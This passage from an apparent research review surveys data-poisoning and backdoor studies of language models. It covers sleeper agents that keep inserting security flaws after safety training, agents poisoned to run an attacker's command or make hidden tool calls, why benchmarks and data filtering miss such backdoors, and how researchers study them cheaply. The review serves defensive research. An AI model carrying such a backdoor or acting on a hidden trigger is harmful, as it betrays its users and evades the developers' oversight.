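Their own measurements don't show this overwriting. With dialogue poison and the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter models never produced the command before SFT, but produced it on 3.3% of prompts in 32 attempts after SFT, 3.8% after DPO and 3.2% after GRPO. The dialogues may have taught a pattern that SFT then erased, or the models may never have learned to apply the pattern outside the templates in the poison. Testing the base models in those templates would distinguish between these explanations.

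Other experiments show that poison written as dialogue is not always fragile. Zhang and colleagues wrote all their poison as dialogues, and the gibberish and prompt-leaking backdoors survived. In Graf and colleagues' two largest models, poison without dialogue markers kept even less of its effect than poison with them, though the unmarked poison was still in question-and-answer form.

The better format may depend on the behaviour. To produce gibberish, a model only has to recognise the trigger and stop making its usual predictions, which it can do in any chat template. To run a particular command, it has to connect the trigger with a specific action and work that action into a new kind of task. The more varied prose may have prepared the agents better for this.

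Researchers could test the belief explanation directly by training one copy of a poisoned agent on documents that deny the false rule, and another copy on normal conversations of the same length. If the agent acts on a belief, the denials should weaken the backdoor more than the conversations do. So far the belief explanation fits the gap between prose and dialogue, but nobody has tested it this way.

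### Suppressed or erased?

When a poisoned behaviour disappears after post-training, the model may have lost it or may only have stopped showing it. In the second case, further training could bring it back.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this difference in small models with known abilities. They wrote some abilities directly into a model's weights and used artificial languages to train others into small networks. They then fine-tuned the models and examined their internals.

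One of their tasks is counting letters. Suppose a model learned in pretraining to count the a's in a string, and is then fine-tuned to give the number of b's. Every fine-tuning string has exactly two more b's than a's, so the model can get the right answer by counting the a's and adding two. Given a string with three a's and nine b's, such a model would answer five, because it still counts a's and has only learned to add two.

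The researchers call such a correction a wrapper. Three kinds of evidence suggested that fine-tuning often adds a wrapper and leaves the original ability in place:

- Removing a few weights or neurons could make the model use its old ability again.
- A simple linear classifier could still read the old answer from the model's internal state.
- Training on a little of the original data brought the old ability back after only a few updates.

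The first result is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the model and its behaviour changed with it. They found support for their conclusions in models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. But even these models are far from a modern chatbot, and the researchers fine-tuned them with low learning rates.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar effect of DPO in GPT2-medium, a small language model with 24 layers. Part of each layer adds up stored vectors, weighted by how well the model's current state matches each vector's key:

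output = Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ.

Here x is the current state, kᵢ is a key, vᵢ is the stored vector and σ is a function that keeps positive values and reduces most of the negative ones to nearly zero. Each stored vector makes some words more probable and others less so.

The researchers first trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal state, and used it to find 128 stored vectors that promote toxic words. To check that these vectors affected the model's output, they subtracted one during text generation, and the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

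Lee and colleagues then applied DPO with pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which reduced the toxicity score to 0.208. The toxic vectors hardly changed. The cosine similarity between each set of parameters before and after DPO was above 0.99, where 1 means that the direction is identical. Small changes across many layers had shifted the model's state so that it no longer matched the toxic keys. If the dot product of the state and a key (x · k) falls from 0.5 to −0.2, for example, the key's vector contributes almost nothing, although both are still there. When they reactivated the vectors, the toxic output returned.

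GPT2-medium's toxicity came from ordinary web text, not from an attacker, and DPO trained directly against it. So the experiment doesn't explain why a backdoor survives training that doesn't target it. But it is relevant to attacks that seem to fail, because it shows that the parts of the model that produce a behaviour can remain even after post-training against that behaviour has made it rarer.

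The results of pretraining poisoning are consistent with this. The trigger that failed to jailbreak the finished chatbots still made them write nonsense, so post-training hadn't removed every trace of it. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models named the right capitals but often failed to use that knowledge in a game, so a repair can also be superficial. Neither result shows that the planted behaviour itself was still present and could return.

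Researchers could apply the revival test to the product preferences that disappeared in Graf and colleagues' larger models. They would briefly train the poisoned model and its clean baseline on the same small set of poison documents. If the poisoned model learns the preference much faster than the baseline, some of it survived post-training. If both learn it at the same speed, SFT probably erased it. Neither Graf and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report such a test.

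### Sleeper agents and other fine-tuned backdoors

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training comes from the "sleeper agents" experiments by Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned backdoors into models after pretraining, including one that made a model write code with security flaws when the trigger was present. They then used reinforcement learning to make the models helpful, honest and harmless, with a second model scoring the answers. According to Zhan and colleagues' summary, the code backdoors remained active. In one configuration, the model inserted flaws slightly more often after this training, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or due to the model's improved abilities.

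This result is consistent with the failure of the jailbreak backdoor in pretraining, because safety training works directly against jailbreaks but is much less relevant to security flaws that appear only after a trigger.

Zhang and colleagues stress that the sleeper agents result starts from a backdoor that already works. Hubinger and colleagues created that backdoor with a large amount of malicious data, in a separate training stage that an outsider who can only publish on the web doesn't control. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would learn the same behaviour from scattered poison documents.

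Fine-tuned backdoors may also differ from pretrained ones in how well they last. Zhan and colleagues used equal numbers of poisoned and normal examples, and the backdoor was the last thing their models learned before clean SFT. In pretraining, poison makes up a tiny share of the text, and the model sees clean documents between poisoned ones. A backdoor that remains at the end of pretraining has already survived a great deal of clean training, so it might be harder to remove. A fine-tuned backdoor might instead resemble one of the thin wrappers that Jain and colleagues found.

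Backdoors planted during pretraining could instead survive less well than those planted by fine-tuning. Concentrated fine-tuning can make the link between trigger and behaviour extremely strong, and strong backdoors survived SFT better in tests by Zhan and colleagues. A few hundred poisoned documents spread across pretraining may produce a much weaker link.

The available results can't show whether the stage at which the poison entered affects its survival, because the studies differ in many other ways. Fine-tuning the backdoor into the 30-billion-parameter coding model also damaged its normal abilities, reducing the software tasks it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. Hu and colleagues saw no comparable damage from pretraining poison. So clean SFT started from a badly disrupted model in one study and an ordinary base model in the other. A fair comparison would plant the same behaviour with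 the same trigger at each stage, match the success rates before post-training, and then train both models on the same clean data.

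## Why do standard benchmarks miss a poisoned model?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which developers use to compare models. Poisoned models score about as well as clean ones because few or none of the questions test the behavior that the poison changed. A backdoor activates only when its trigger appears in the prompt, and standard tests don't contain the trigger. A falsehood planted without a trigger can change answers in ordinary use, but it affects so few test questions that the change in score is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

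### The scores

The table collects the published comparisons. None of the tests contain the trigger. The Pythia averages are calculated from the study's eight separate scores.

| Poisoned models | Test | Clean baseline | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues, medical models | Open benchmarks commonly used for medical models | – | Match the baseline |
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish backdoor | Share of gibberish answers | – | No visible difference |
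| Zhang and colleagues, all attacks | Eight benchmarks | 47–51% | No significant difference |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia with a language switch | Eight benchmarks | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter base models | Five benchmarks | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter agents after GRPO | First token of a command correct | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| The same agents | Whole command correct | 11.9% | 11.5% |
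| Souly and colleagues, Llama with a jailbreak backdoor from fine-tuning | ARC-Easy (simpler science questions) | 50% | 75% |
| The same model | ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 41% | 54% |
| The same model | PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 58% | 69% |

Hu and colleagues' 58.5% is an average over 12 poisoned models, with two triggers, two kinds of poison and three random seeds, while the 58.3% comes from a single clean model. At the two smaller sizes, the averages also differed by less than one point. The agents' test had only 300 prompts, which gives the clean agent's 64.6% a standard error of about 2.8 points. The poisoned agents' 2.6-point lead could easily be due to chance, and the test could also miss a real loss of the same size.

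In the Pythia comparison, the largest change was a drop of 1.0 point on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. When Souly and colleagues ran the clean model on this test, its score differed from the published one by 1.5 points, so the drop is smaller than the difference between two measurements of the same model. They also measured the poisoned model after 995 steps of clean training, when its backdoor had already weakened, so the result doesn't show what the scores would have been right after the poisoning.

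The Llama model scored 95% on ARC-Easy before this fine-tuning, 75% after poisoned fine-tuning, and 50% after clean fine-tuning. A developer who saw only the first two scores might blame the poison for the drop, even though clean fine-tuning caused a larger one. Souly and colleagues attribute part of both drops to the fine-tuning data, which contained no multiple-choice questions, so the models often failed to answer with a letter. They suggest that the poisoned model did better because its data were more varied.

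The two Llama models also refused harmless requests that merely sound dangerous more often than the original model, which refused 6 of 100. The clean fine-tuned model refused 29 and the poisoned one 39. The 10-point difference between these two has a standard error of about 6.7, so it is only weak evidence that the poison increased refusals.

### Scores that can hardly fall

Some of these tests were too hard for the models, so they were poor at detecting damage. Clean 7-billion-parameter models from Zhang and colleagues scored 25% on ARC-Challenge and 21% on OpenBookQA, two science tests with four options per question, where guessing would give about 25%. They scored 53% and 55% on two tests with two options per question, where guessing would give about 50%.

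A model that is already guessing can't lose much accuracy through general damage, so half of the eight benchmarks in that study provide little evidence about whether poison harmed the largest model. Hu and colleagues likewise note that their models scored near chance on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

This weakness could hide broad damage to a model's abilities, but a backdoor would stay hidden even in a much more capable model.

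### No trigger in the test

If a share f of the test questions contains the trigger, a model's score is

score = (1 − f) × s₀ + f × s₁,

where s₀ is its accuracy without the trigger and s₁ its accuracy with it. On a standard benchmark f is zero, so the score equals s₀ even if the model fails every time it sees the trigger. Suppose that one question in 10,000 did contain the trigger by accident. A model that got 60% of the other questions right and failed on that one would score 59.994%.

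The attack must also leave s₀ almost unchanged, which is easy when only a small share of the data is poisoned. At a poison rate of 0.1%, a model trained on 100 billion tokens still gets 99.9 billion clean ones, and losing a thousandth of the training text has little effect on general ability.

Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because f stays at zero. A test on ordinary text has the same problem. Discussing their gibberish experiment, Zhang and colleagues warn that standard tests may not uncover a backdoor unless the tester knows the trigger.

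The ordinary trigger in Hu and colleagues' agents is a partial exception. It consists of file paths containing a company's name, which a general benchmark is unlikely to include. The company itself could easily write a test that includes them, even without suspecting that its name is the trigger. The attack succeeded in an average of 50.9% of attempts, so if the company gave the agent ten of its own setup tasks in a sandbox, the attacker's command would appear at least once with a probability above 99.9%. This assumes that the tasks resemble those in the experiment and that the attempts are independent.

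### Too few questions about the subject

Poisoning that works without a trigger is easier to detect than triggered poisoning, but a general benchmark has few questions on any one subject. If one question in 1,000 concerns the poisoned subject and the model gets every such question wrong, its score falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The standard error of a score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that gets 70% right, this is about 1.4 points on 1,000 questions and 0.46 points on 10,000. To make 0.1 points twice the standard error, the test would need about 840,000 questions.

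Comparing the two models on the same questions is more sensitive, because questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. The standard error of the difference is then roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of questions and d is the share that only one model gets right. If d is 10%, a test with 10,000 questions has a standard error of 0.32 points, still three times the effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 points would take about 400,000 questions.

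Real poisoning has a smaller effect than reversing every answer. Graf and colleagues shifted product preferences by about 20 points in their base models. On a test where one question in 1,000 is about the product, that shift would change the score by only 0.02 points. Questions about product preferences also have no correct answer, so most benchmarks leave them out.

A medical benchmark has more questions on the topics that medical poison targets, but still too few to reveal the damage. Suppose an exam has 1,300 questions, 26 of them about vaccines, and poison makes an extra 4.8% of the vaccine answers wrong. That adds about one mistake and lowers the score by 0.1 percentage points, well within the standard error of 1.4 points for a model that gets 40% right.

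The format of a benchmark can also hide poisoning. Alber and colleagues' reviewers read whole passages, in which a model can add a dangerous claim that nobody asked about. A multiple-choice exam only records which option the model picks, so a model could answer correctly and still repeat the falsehood when a patient asks an open question. *Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs*, an article about the study, therefore calls for validation beyond conventional benchmarks.

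The same problem arises when someone edits a finished model's weights instead of its training data. Han and colleagues inserted false medical facts this way. They tested 1,025 such facts and found that the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks.

### How much does poison harm a model in general?

Benchmarks might still catch poison that makes the whole model slightly worse. Halder and colleagues describe this damage with the power law Δ ≈ C × εᵃ, where Δ is the relative rise in clean perplexity and ε is the poison rate.

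Their argument that a smooth model gives a = 2 is easiest to follow with a single parameter θ. Suppose the loss on clean text is θ²/2, so the best value is 0, and the loss on poison is (θ − 1)²/2, so the best value is 1. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − ε) × θ²/2 + ε × (θ − 1)²/2.

The minimum is at θ = ε, where the clean loss is ε²/2. That loss is 0.005 with 10% poison and 0.00005 with 1% poison, a hundred times less.

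The general result has the same form. If h is the curvature of the clean loss at its minimum and g is the extra slope that poison adds there, the parameter moves by about −εg/h and the damage is about

Δ ≈ ε²g²/(2h).

This formula assumes that the model starts at the minimum of the clean loss and that the loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction. If training stops before reaching the minimum, the clean loss still has a slope, which adds a term proportional to ε. That would allow a = 1 but not a fractional value of a.

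Halder and colleagues measured larger fractional exponents and a larger C in larger models at a comparable point in training, so no single exponent describes language models in general.

Their explanation starts from h in the formula, which is tiny in directions where the loss is almost flat. Even a little poison can eventually move the model a long way in those directions, but the flatter the direction, the longer this takes. The total damage therefore depends on both the poison rate and how many directions training has reached.

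In one version of the theory, the error that remains from incomplete clean training shrinks with training time T as T^(−β), while the influence of poison grows as T^γ. At the time when their effects balance, the exponent is

a = 2β/(β + γ).

For example, if β is 2 and γ is 1, a is 4/3. If the remaining clean error shrinks extremely fast, β is very large and a returns to 2.

The researchers found evidence of the necessary flat directions in a 168-million-parameter model trained on up to 3 billion tokens. This supports one step of the explanation, but they also assume that their training runs ended near the time when the two effects balance.

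The consequences for benchmarks are much the same whether or not this explanation is right. Suppose a poison rate of 10% raises clean perplexity by 10%. The table uses a power law to extrapolate from that hypothetical figure down to the poison rates in the backdoor studies.

| Exponent a | Rise in perplexity at 0.1% poison | Rise in perplexity at 0.001% poison |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.46% | 0.02% |
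| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1.5 | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.0000001% |

A developer would struggle to attribute any of these changes to poison, since small changes in the training recipe can also affect perplexity. Halder and colleagues' theory allows an exponent well below 2/3 in small models late in training, which would mean more damage at low poison rates. They also warn that the law may not hold at arbitrarily low rates.

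Δ is an average over clean text, which doesn't contain the trigger, so it can be zero in a model whose backdoor works every time. Conversely, random poison can measurably reduce quality without producing any behaviour that an attacker could use. A good perplexity score therefore rules out broad damage at most.

### An answer that never appears in the training text

If testing the model fails, a developer might search the training data instead. For example, a developer who has found a backdoor's trigger could look for every document that contains it. This should work for the poison in the studies above, because the poisoned documents contain the trigger together with the planted behaviour or a description of it.

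In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught language models to answer secret prompts with secret responses, neither of which appeared in the training data. They used gradient-based optimisation to create other texts that would teach the models to connect the two. These poisoned texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and the models, which the researchers pretrained from scratch, lost no performance on benchmarks.

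Training on a poison text can make a secret response more probable even if the two texts have no words in common. This happens when the gradients for the two texts have a positive dot product. The same kind of dot product predicts whether clean training weakens a backdoor.

Bouaziz and colleagues intended the method for dataset owners who want to prove that someone trained on their data. An owner gives the secret prompt to a suspect model and checks how well its answer matches the secret response. In their test, the probability of such a good match by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. For comparison, the probability of correctly guessing 12 random tokens in a row from a vocabulary of 50,000 is about 10⁻⁵⁶.

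Someone who knows the prompt can detect the backdoor in one test with practically no doubt, but the prompt can't be found by reading the training data. Souly and colleagues point out that defenders therefore can't rely on data filtering alone to rule out a backdoor.

The result concerns a secret sequence of tokens, not a harmful behaviour that has to work in many situations. Optimised text may also look unnatural, in which case a filter for improbable text might catch some of it even if the defender doesn't know the secret.

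### Comparing with a clean model

The poisoning studies detect small effects because the researchers can compare the poisoned model with one trained without the poison. A developer who suspects poison usually has no such clean model, because training one requires knowing which documents to leave out. The developer could train a second model without a suspicious source, such as pages from one website, and compare the two. This requires another training run and tests only that source.

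Comparing the model with an older one or a competitor's costs less but is less reliable. If the two models give different answers about printers, one may have been trained on more recent reviews. If their answers match, both may have been trained on the same poisoned pages. The Llama results above show how much a difference in training can matter even without poison.

Facts are easier to test than preferences because a tester can check a factual answer without comparing it to other models' answers. If a model outputs that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest, the output is wrong, but the error alone doesn't show that anyone planted it.

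### Questions about named subjects

A developer can also replace the general test with many questions about a subject that an attacker might choose. On 400 questions about one pair of products, a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the 20-point shift in Graf and colleagues' base models would be obvious in a comparison with a clean baseline.

After SFT, the shift in the largest model tested was only 2.6 points at the highest poison rate. For a difference that small to be twice its standard error, a tester would need about 3,000 questions for each model. The real number would be higher because many of the questions would be near-copies of each other.

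The developer also has to guess which subject the poison targets. Testing 10,000 product pairs at the usual 5% significance threshold would produce about 500 false alarms even if neither model were poisoned. A threshold of one in 100,000 would reduce the expected number to 0.1, and 400 questions per pair would still detect about nine in ten shifts of 20 points.

That makes four million questions per model. This is feasible if a program compares the probabilities of prepared answers, as Zhang and colleagues did, but not if clinicians have to read medical passages. The approach also fails if the attacker picks a subject that isn't on the list.

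### Searching for the trigger

Finding a trigger by trying random strings is impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 32 years.

Souly and colleagues describe several older methods that avoid this search:

- Input inspection looks for unusual text, such as tokens with high perplexity. Real data contain many harmless oddities, so this can cause false alarms, and an ordinary file path would not stand out.
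- Trigger reconstruction tries to recover the trigger from the model. Some methods look for suspicious neurons and then generate text that activates them. Another method, from 2022, treats the choice of words as a set of adjustable weights and uses optimisation to find likely trigger words.
- Model inspection trains a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. It needs examples of both, and they may not resemble the next attack.

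Reconstructing the trigger is easier if similar strings also have some effect, because that effect can guide the search. In the poisoned Llama model, 7% of prompts with a similar-looking string set off the backdoor. Pythia also reacted to some similar strings right after the poisoning, but clean pretraining soon restored almost normal behaviour. Souly and colleagues note that this makes early poison harder to detect. A method that finds backdoors added during fine-tuning may therefore do worse on those added during pretraining, where a lot of clean text usually follows the poison.

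A search can also find a string that nobody planted. Attackers already use optimisation to find inputs that jailbreak clean models, so a string that makes a chatbot answer harmful requests doesn't prove poisoning. If it works equally well on unrelated models, it is probably an ordinary jailbreak. A string that reliably makes the model output one particular server's address would be much stronger evidence of poisoning.

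False alarms matter most when poisoned models are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If ten of 1,000 models are poisoned, it would flag nine of them and about 50 clean models, so only 15% of its alarms would be correct. A scanner that also returns a trigger makes false alarms easier to identify, because the developer can test the string many times and see what it does.

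The main experiments don't show how often a scanner would find pretraining backdoors or raise false alarms, because Zhang and colleagues, Souly and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues did not try to recover triggers from their poisoned models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers should put harmless backdoors into large pretraining runs. Researchers could then run a scanner on these models and on clean ones, without giving it the triggers, and count the backdoors it finds and its false alarms.

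## How can pretraining poisoning be studied at an affordable cost?

Researchers can save money by training smaller models, shortening the run, starting from a saved checkpoint, combining several experiments in one run, or fine-tuning a finished model. These methods mostly reproduce the finding from full pretraining runs that the number of poison examples matters more than their share of the data. They are less reliable for estimating how many examples an attacker needs, and there is little evidence on whether they predict what survives post-training.

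### What a training run costs

A common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Computing the gradients takes about twice as much work again, which brings the total to six operations. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ = 4.2 × 10²¹ operations.

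In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens in 15 days, using one machine with eight H100 chips. The other times in the table are scaled from those 15 days in proportion to the number of operations.

| Training run | Operations | Time on the same machine |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters, 100 extra steps | 8.7 × 10¹⁸ | 2 hours |
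| 600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 8 hours |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 15 days |
| 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 19 days |
| 7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 33 days |
| 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 2.0 × 10²² | 5 months |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters, 5.9 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²³ | 5 years |

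These times are rough, because large models often use the hardware more efficiently than small ones. If the training set is Chinchilla-optimal, D is 20 × P and the training compute is 120 × P², so a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute to train.

Every combination of behaviour, poison rate and random seed needs its own training run. Two behaviours at five poison rates with three seeds each would take 30 runs, plus clean baselines. Estimated by the same rule, the 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, as much as pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 once. The nine largest models account for more than 70% of that.

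Cost also limits which questions researchers can answer. Zhang and colleagues lowered the poison rate only for their most potent attack, which makes the model produce gibberish, so their minimum of 0.001% doesn't apply to the other three behaviours. Hu and colleagues had limited compute and trained their low-rate models with a single seed, although chance affects results most when a backdoor barely works.

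### What the substitutes keep and lose

| Substitute | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Small models trained from scratch | Poison scattered through web text; the normal order of training stages | Abilities that only larger models have |
| A fraction of the full token budget | Model size and a complete learning-rate schedule | Most of the clean text, and the time to forget |
| Poisoning from a saved checkpoint | A real model partway through pretraining | Poison spread thinly over the whole run |
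| Several experiments in one run | Everything in an ordinary run of that size | Certainty that the experiments don't affect each other |
| Fine-tuning a finished model | A capable assistant and many cheap repeats | The surrounding web text; the normal order of training stages |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic documents | The same, with poison that looks like ordinary prose | The same |

### Smaller models and shorter runs

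For attacks that make a model output gibberish, experiments on a small model would have correctly predicted the result on a large one. The same 250 poisoned documents worked at both 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and one Chinchilla-optimal training run at the smaller size takes about 470 times less compute.

Small models are a poor guide to some other behaviours. A researcher who could afford only Hu and colleagues' smallest model would have greatly underestimated their agent backdoor. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, product preferences survived SFT better in the smallest model than in the larger ones, so a researcher who tested only the smallest would have overestimated how well they persist in larger models.

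Bordt and Pawelczyk also found that how small a model can be used depends on the behaviour being studied. They trained models with 179 million, 546 million, 1.5 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on data with the same changes. The prompt-leaking backdoor worked even in the smallest model, but that model couldn't solve simple maths problems that the larger ones had learned to solve from the same text. An attack that needs reasoning could therefore fail in a small model and still work in a larger one.

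Shortening the training run keeps the model's size but leaves it less capable. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 5% of the full token budget, and it scored 12 points below the original OLMo. The clean version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Train Once, Answer All* was trained on a similar share and averaged 43.0% on a different set of 16 benchmarks, against 45.8% for the fully trained model. The smaller gap probably has to do with the number of training tokens per parameter, which was 140 for this model and 14 for Zhang and colleagues' model.

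Similar benchmark scores don't mean that poison would have a similar effect. A longer run also gives a model more time to forget. Bordt and Pawelczyk measured this by inserting benchmark questions with their answers early in training, then continuing for about five times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens. Questions that had appeared 144 times still had a significant effect on the model, but those repeated an intermediate number of times did not. Questions with the fewest repeats also appeared to have an effect, which the researchers attribute to differences between the groups of questions.

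A short run could therefore overstate the effect of weak poison. The most direct check is Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, which needed between 100 and 250 documents regardless of run length. But for a given model size, the longest run was only four times as long as the shortest. No study has compared the same poisoned model at 5% and 100% of a production-length run.

### Starting from a saved checkpoint

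Some developers publish checkpoints from the middle of pretraining, and a researcher can resume training from one of these on poisoned data. The researcher also needs the optimizer state for the resumed run to resemble the original. AdamW, the usual optimizer, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradients and squared gradients, and uses them to set the size of the next update. Without these averages, the first updates after the restart would differ from the original run's.

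Souly and colleagues used Pythia's published optimizer states and kept its batch size. Training for 100 steps covers about 0.07% of Pythia's full run. The learning rate falls during training, which complicates comparisons between checkpoints, so they tested three checkpoints both at a shared learning rate and at each checkpoint's original rate. The language-switch backdoor needed roughly the same number of poisoned batches either way, although results for the earliest checkpoint were noisier at its original, higher rate.

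In their runs from scratch and from checkpoints, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. The results can't establish that both methods require the same minimum number, because the models trained from scratch learned to produce gibberish and those resumed from checkpoints learned to switch to German.

Bordt and Pawelczyk provide a closer comparison because they planted the prompt-leaking backdoor in both a full run and a short one. In the full run, the model saw about 210 million tokens of this poison among 210 billion. In the short run, they trained a clean checkpoint for 100 steps with about 1% poison, or 2 million tokens. The trigger clearly increased leakage in both cases. A short run can therefore show whether a model can learn this behaviour, at least at 1.5 billion parameters.

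Poisoning only the last 100 steps is a weaker guide to how long the behaviour lasts, because the researcher tests the model shortly after it has seen the poison. In a full run, most poison is followed by a lot of clean text. In another experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk added random noise to the model's input for some training texts and later tested whether they could detect the noise's influence. Detection worked better for texts that the model had seen late in training, which points to the same problem.

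### Ten experiments in one run

Poisoning usually changes so little of the training data that one training run can include several experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore put ten experiments into a single run, including two of Zhang and colleagues' backdoors. Together, the ten changed 3.7 billion of the 210 billion tokens, or 1.8%. Training a separate model for each experiment would have taken about 1.9 × 10²² operations in total, nearly as many as training one 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens.

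| Experiment | Tokens changed | Result in the 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Two backdoors | 235 million | The triggers cause prompt leakage and gibberish |
| Texts about invented places and events | 26 million | Answers 25% of questions about them correctly |
| School maths problems | 180 million | Solves 51.5% of five-step problems (clean model: 5.8%) |
| Benchmark questions with answers | 106 million | Scores rise by 1 point after 4 repeats and 19 points after 144 |
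| Conversations with unusual tokens added | 246 million | Rare tokens make it easiest to detect that the model trained on a text |
| Removal of 1,000 memorised passages | 1.1 billion | Still completes 74.4% of them word for word |
| Random noise added to the input | 210 million | Detectable after training |
| Whole batches replaced | 19 million | Forgets much of what it learned from each batch |
| News articles for research on unlearning | 152 million | None reported |
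| Other web text, for another research group | 1.5 billion | None reported |

The prompt-leaking poison made up 0.1% of the tokens and the gibberish poison 0.01%. Bordt and Pawelczyk used Zhang and colleagues' code to generate both and the same measures of success, but gave each behaviour its own trigger so that one model could learn both. Each trigger had a significant effect on the poisoned model and none on the clean one, and without the triggers the two models behaved similarly. This is the first evidence that two of Zhang and colleagues' backdoors can work in the same model.

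The clean baseline also took little compute. Bordt and Pawelczyk copied the architecture, initial parameters and data order of OLMo-2-1B, a model with published checkpoints. Their run followed OLMo's learning-rate schedule for the first 90,000 of 100,000 steps, so they only had to train the published checkpoint for the last 10,000 steps, while the learning rate fell to zero, to get a matching baseline.

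The models trained with and without the experiments performed almost equally well overall. Their losses on held-out text were 2.6100 and 2.6088, and their accuracies on 10,000 benchmark questions were 55.15% and 55.51%. The accuracy gap is smaller than the standard error of either score, which is about 0.5 points.

The replication doesn't cover persistence, but the checkpoints are public and post-training costs much less than pretraining. Another group could put the poisoned model and its baseline through SFT and DPO, and measure how much of each backdoor survives.

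A shared run still needs repeat runs with different random seeds, because all ten experiments depend on the same one. But sharing a run could make finding the minimum poison count much cheaper. A researcher could plant the same behaviour with several triggers, each in a different number of documents, and use one model to plot how the effect changes with the poison count. The benchmark experiment above already does this with different numbers of repeats.

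### Do the experiments affect each other?

Results from ten experiments in one model are only useful if each experiment would have given the same result in its own training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the distribution of each one's outcome doesn't depend on which of the others are present. Checking this directly is impractical because ten experiments can be combined in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways.

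They use short runs from a checkpoint instead. For each experiment j, they train the checkpoint for 100 steps with about 1% of the data replaced by that experiment's data, then measure the outcomes of all the experiments. The effect of experiment j on outcome i is

effect = Yᵢ(with the data of j) − Yᵢ(with no added data).

If the experiments are independent, this should be close to zero whenever i and j differ. A final run includes the data from all the experiments, to detect joint effects that don't appear in any pair. The whole test takes about 1% as many steps as the main run.

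The researchers first checked that the method can find interactions by trying it on benchmarks that are known to overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant interactions among their own experiments, either initially or when they repeated the test on a later checkpoint and on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

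The test could miss small interactions because Bordt and Pawelczyk counted an effect only if it exceeded the full range over which that outcome varied during 2,000 ordinary training steps. They also didn't test the removal of memorised passages, because a checkpoint already trained on those passages can't show what would have happened without them.

For poisoning, a more important gap is that the test included the prompt-leaking data but not the gibberish data. The researchers advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviours, as these do, since each teaches the model to give a strange reply after a strange string. A model might confuse the triggers, or one backdoor might make the other easier to learn. The successful replication makes a large interaction unlikely, but measuring a small one would require separate runs with the same seed and poison. A test of 100 steps also can't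 show whether one backdoor changes how well another survives post-training.

### Fine-tuning a finished model

Fine-tuning is the cheapest substitute for pretraining, and researchers can use it to test behaviours that small pretrained models can't perform. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on 5 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the number needed to pretrain a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

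Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the memory this needs. It leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA.

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the rank (the shared dimension of A and B) is 16, A and B together contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Limiting updates to this form may also change what the model learns from the poison.

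In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune finished models on poisoned data, at a time when almost no one had poisoned pretraining directly. They concluded that larger models are more susceptible. Later pretraining experiments support this only for some behaviours, such as prompt leakage and the agent's command. Even in post-training the evidence is mixed, because Rando and Tramèr found no clear relationship between model size and susceptibility when they poisoned human preference data.

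Fine-tuning and pretraining results agree more closely on the importance of the number of poisoned examples. The fine-tuning evidence includes Souly and colleagues' own runs and *SilentCall* (2026), which reports 161 runs that trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to make hidden tool calls as an agent. The *SilentCall* runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor never reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data, but it often did with about 1,000 or more.

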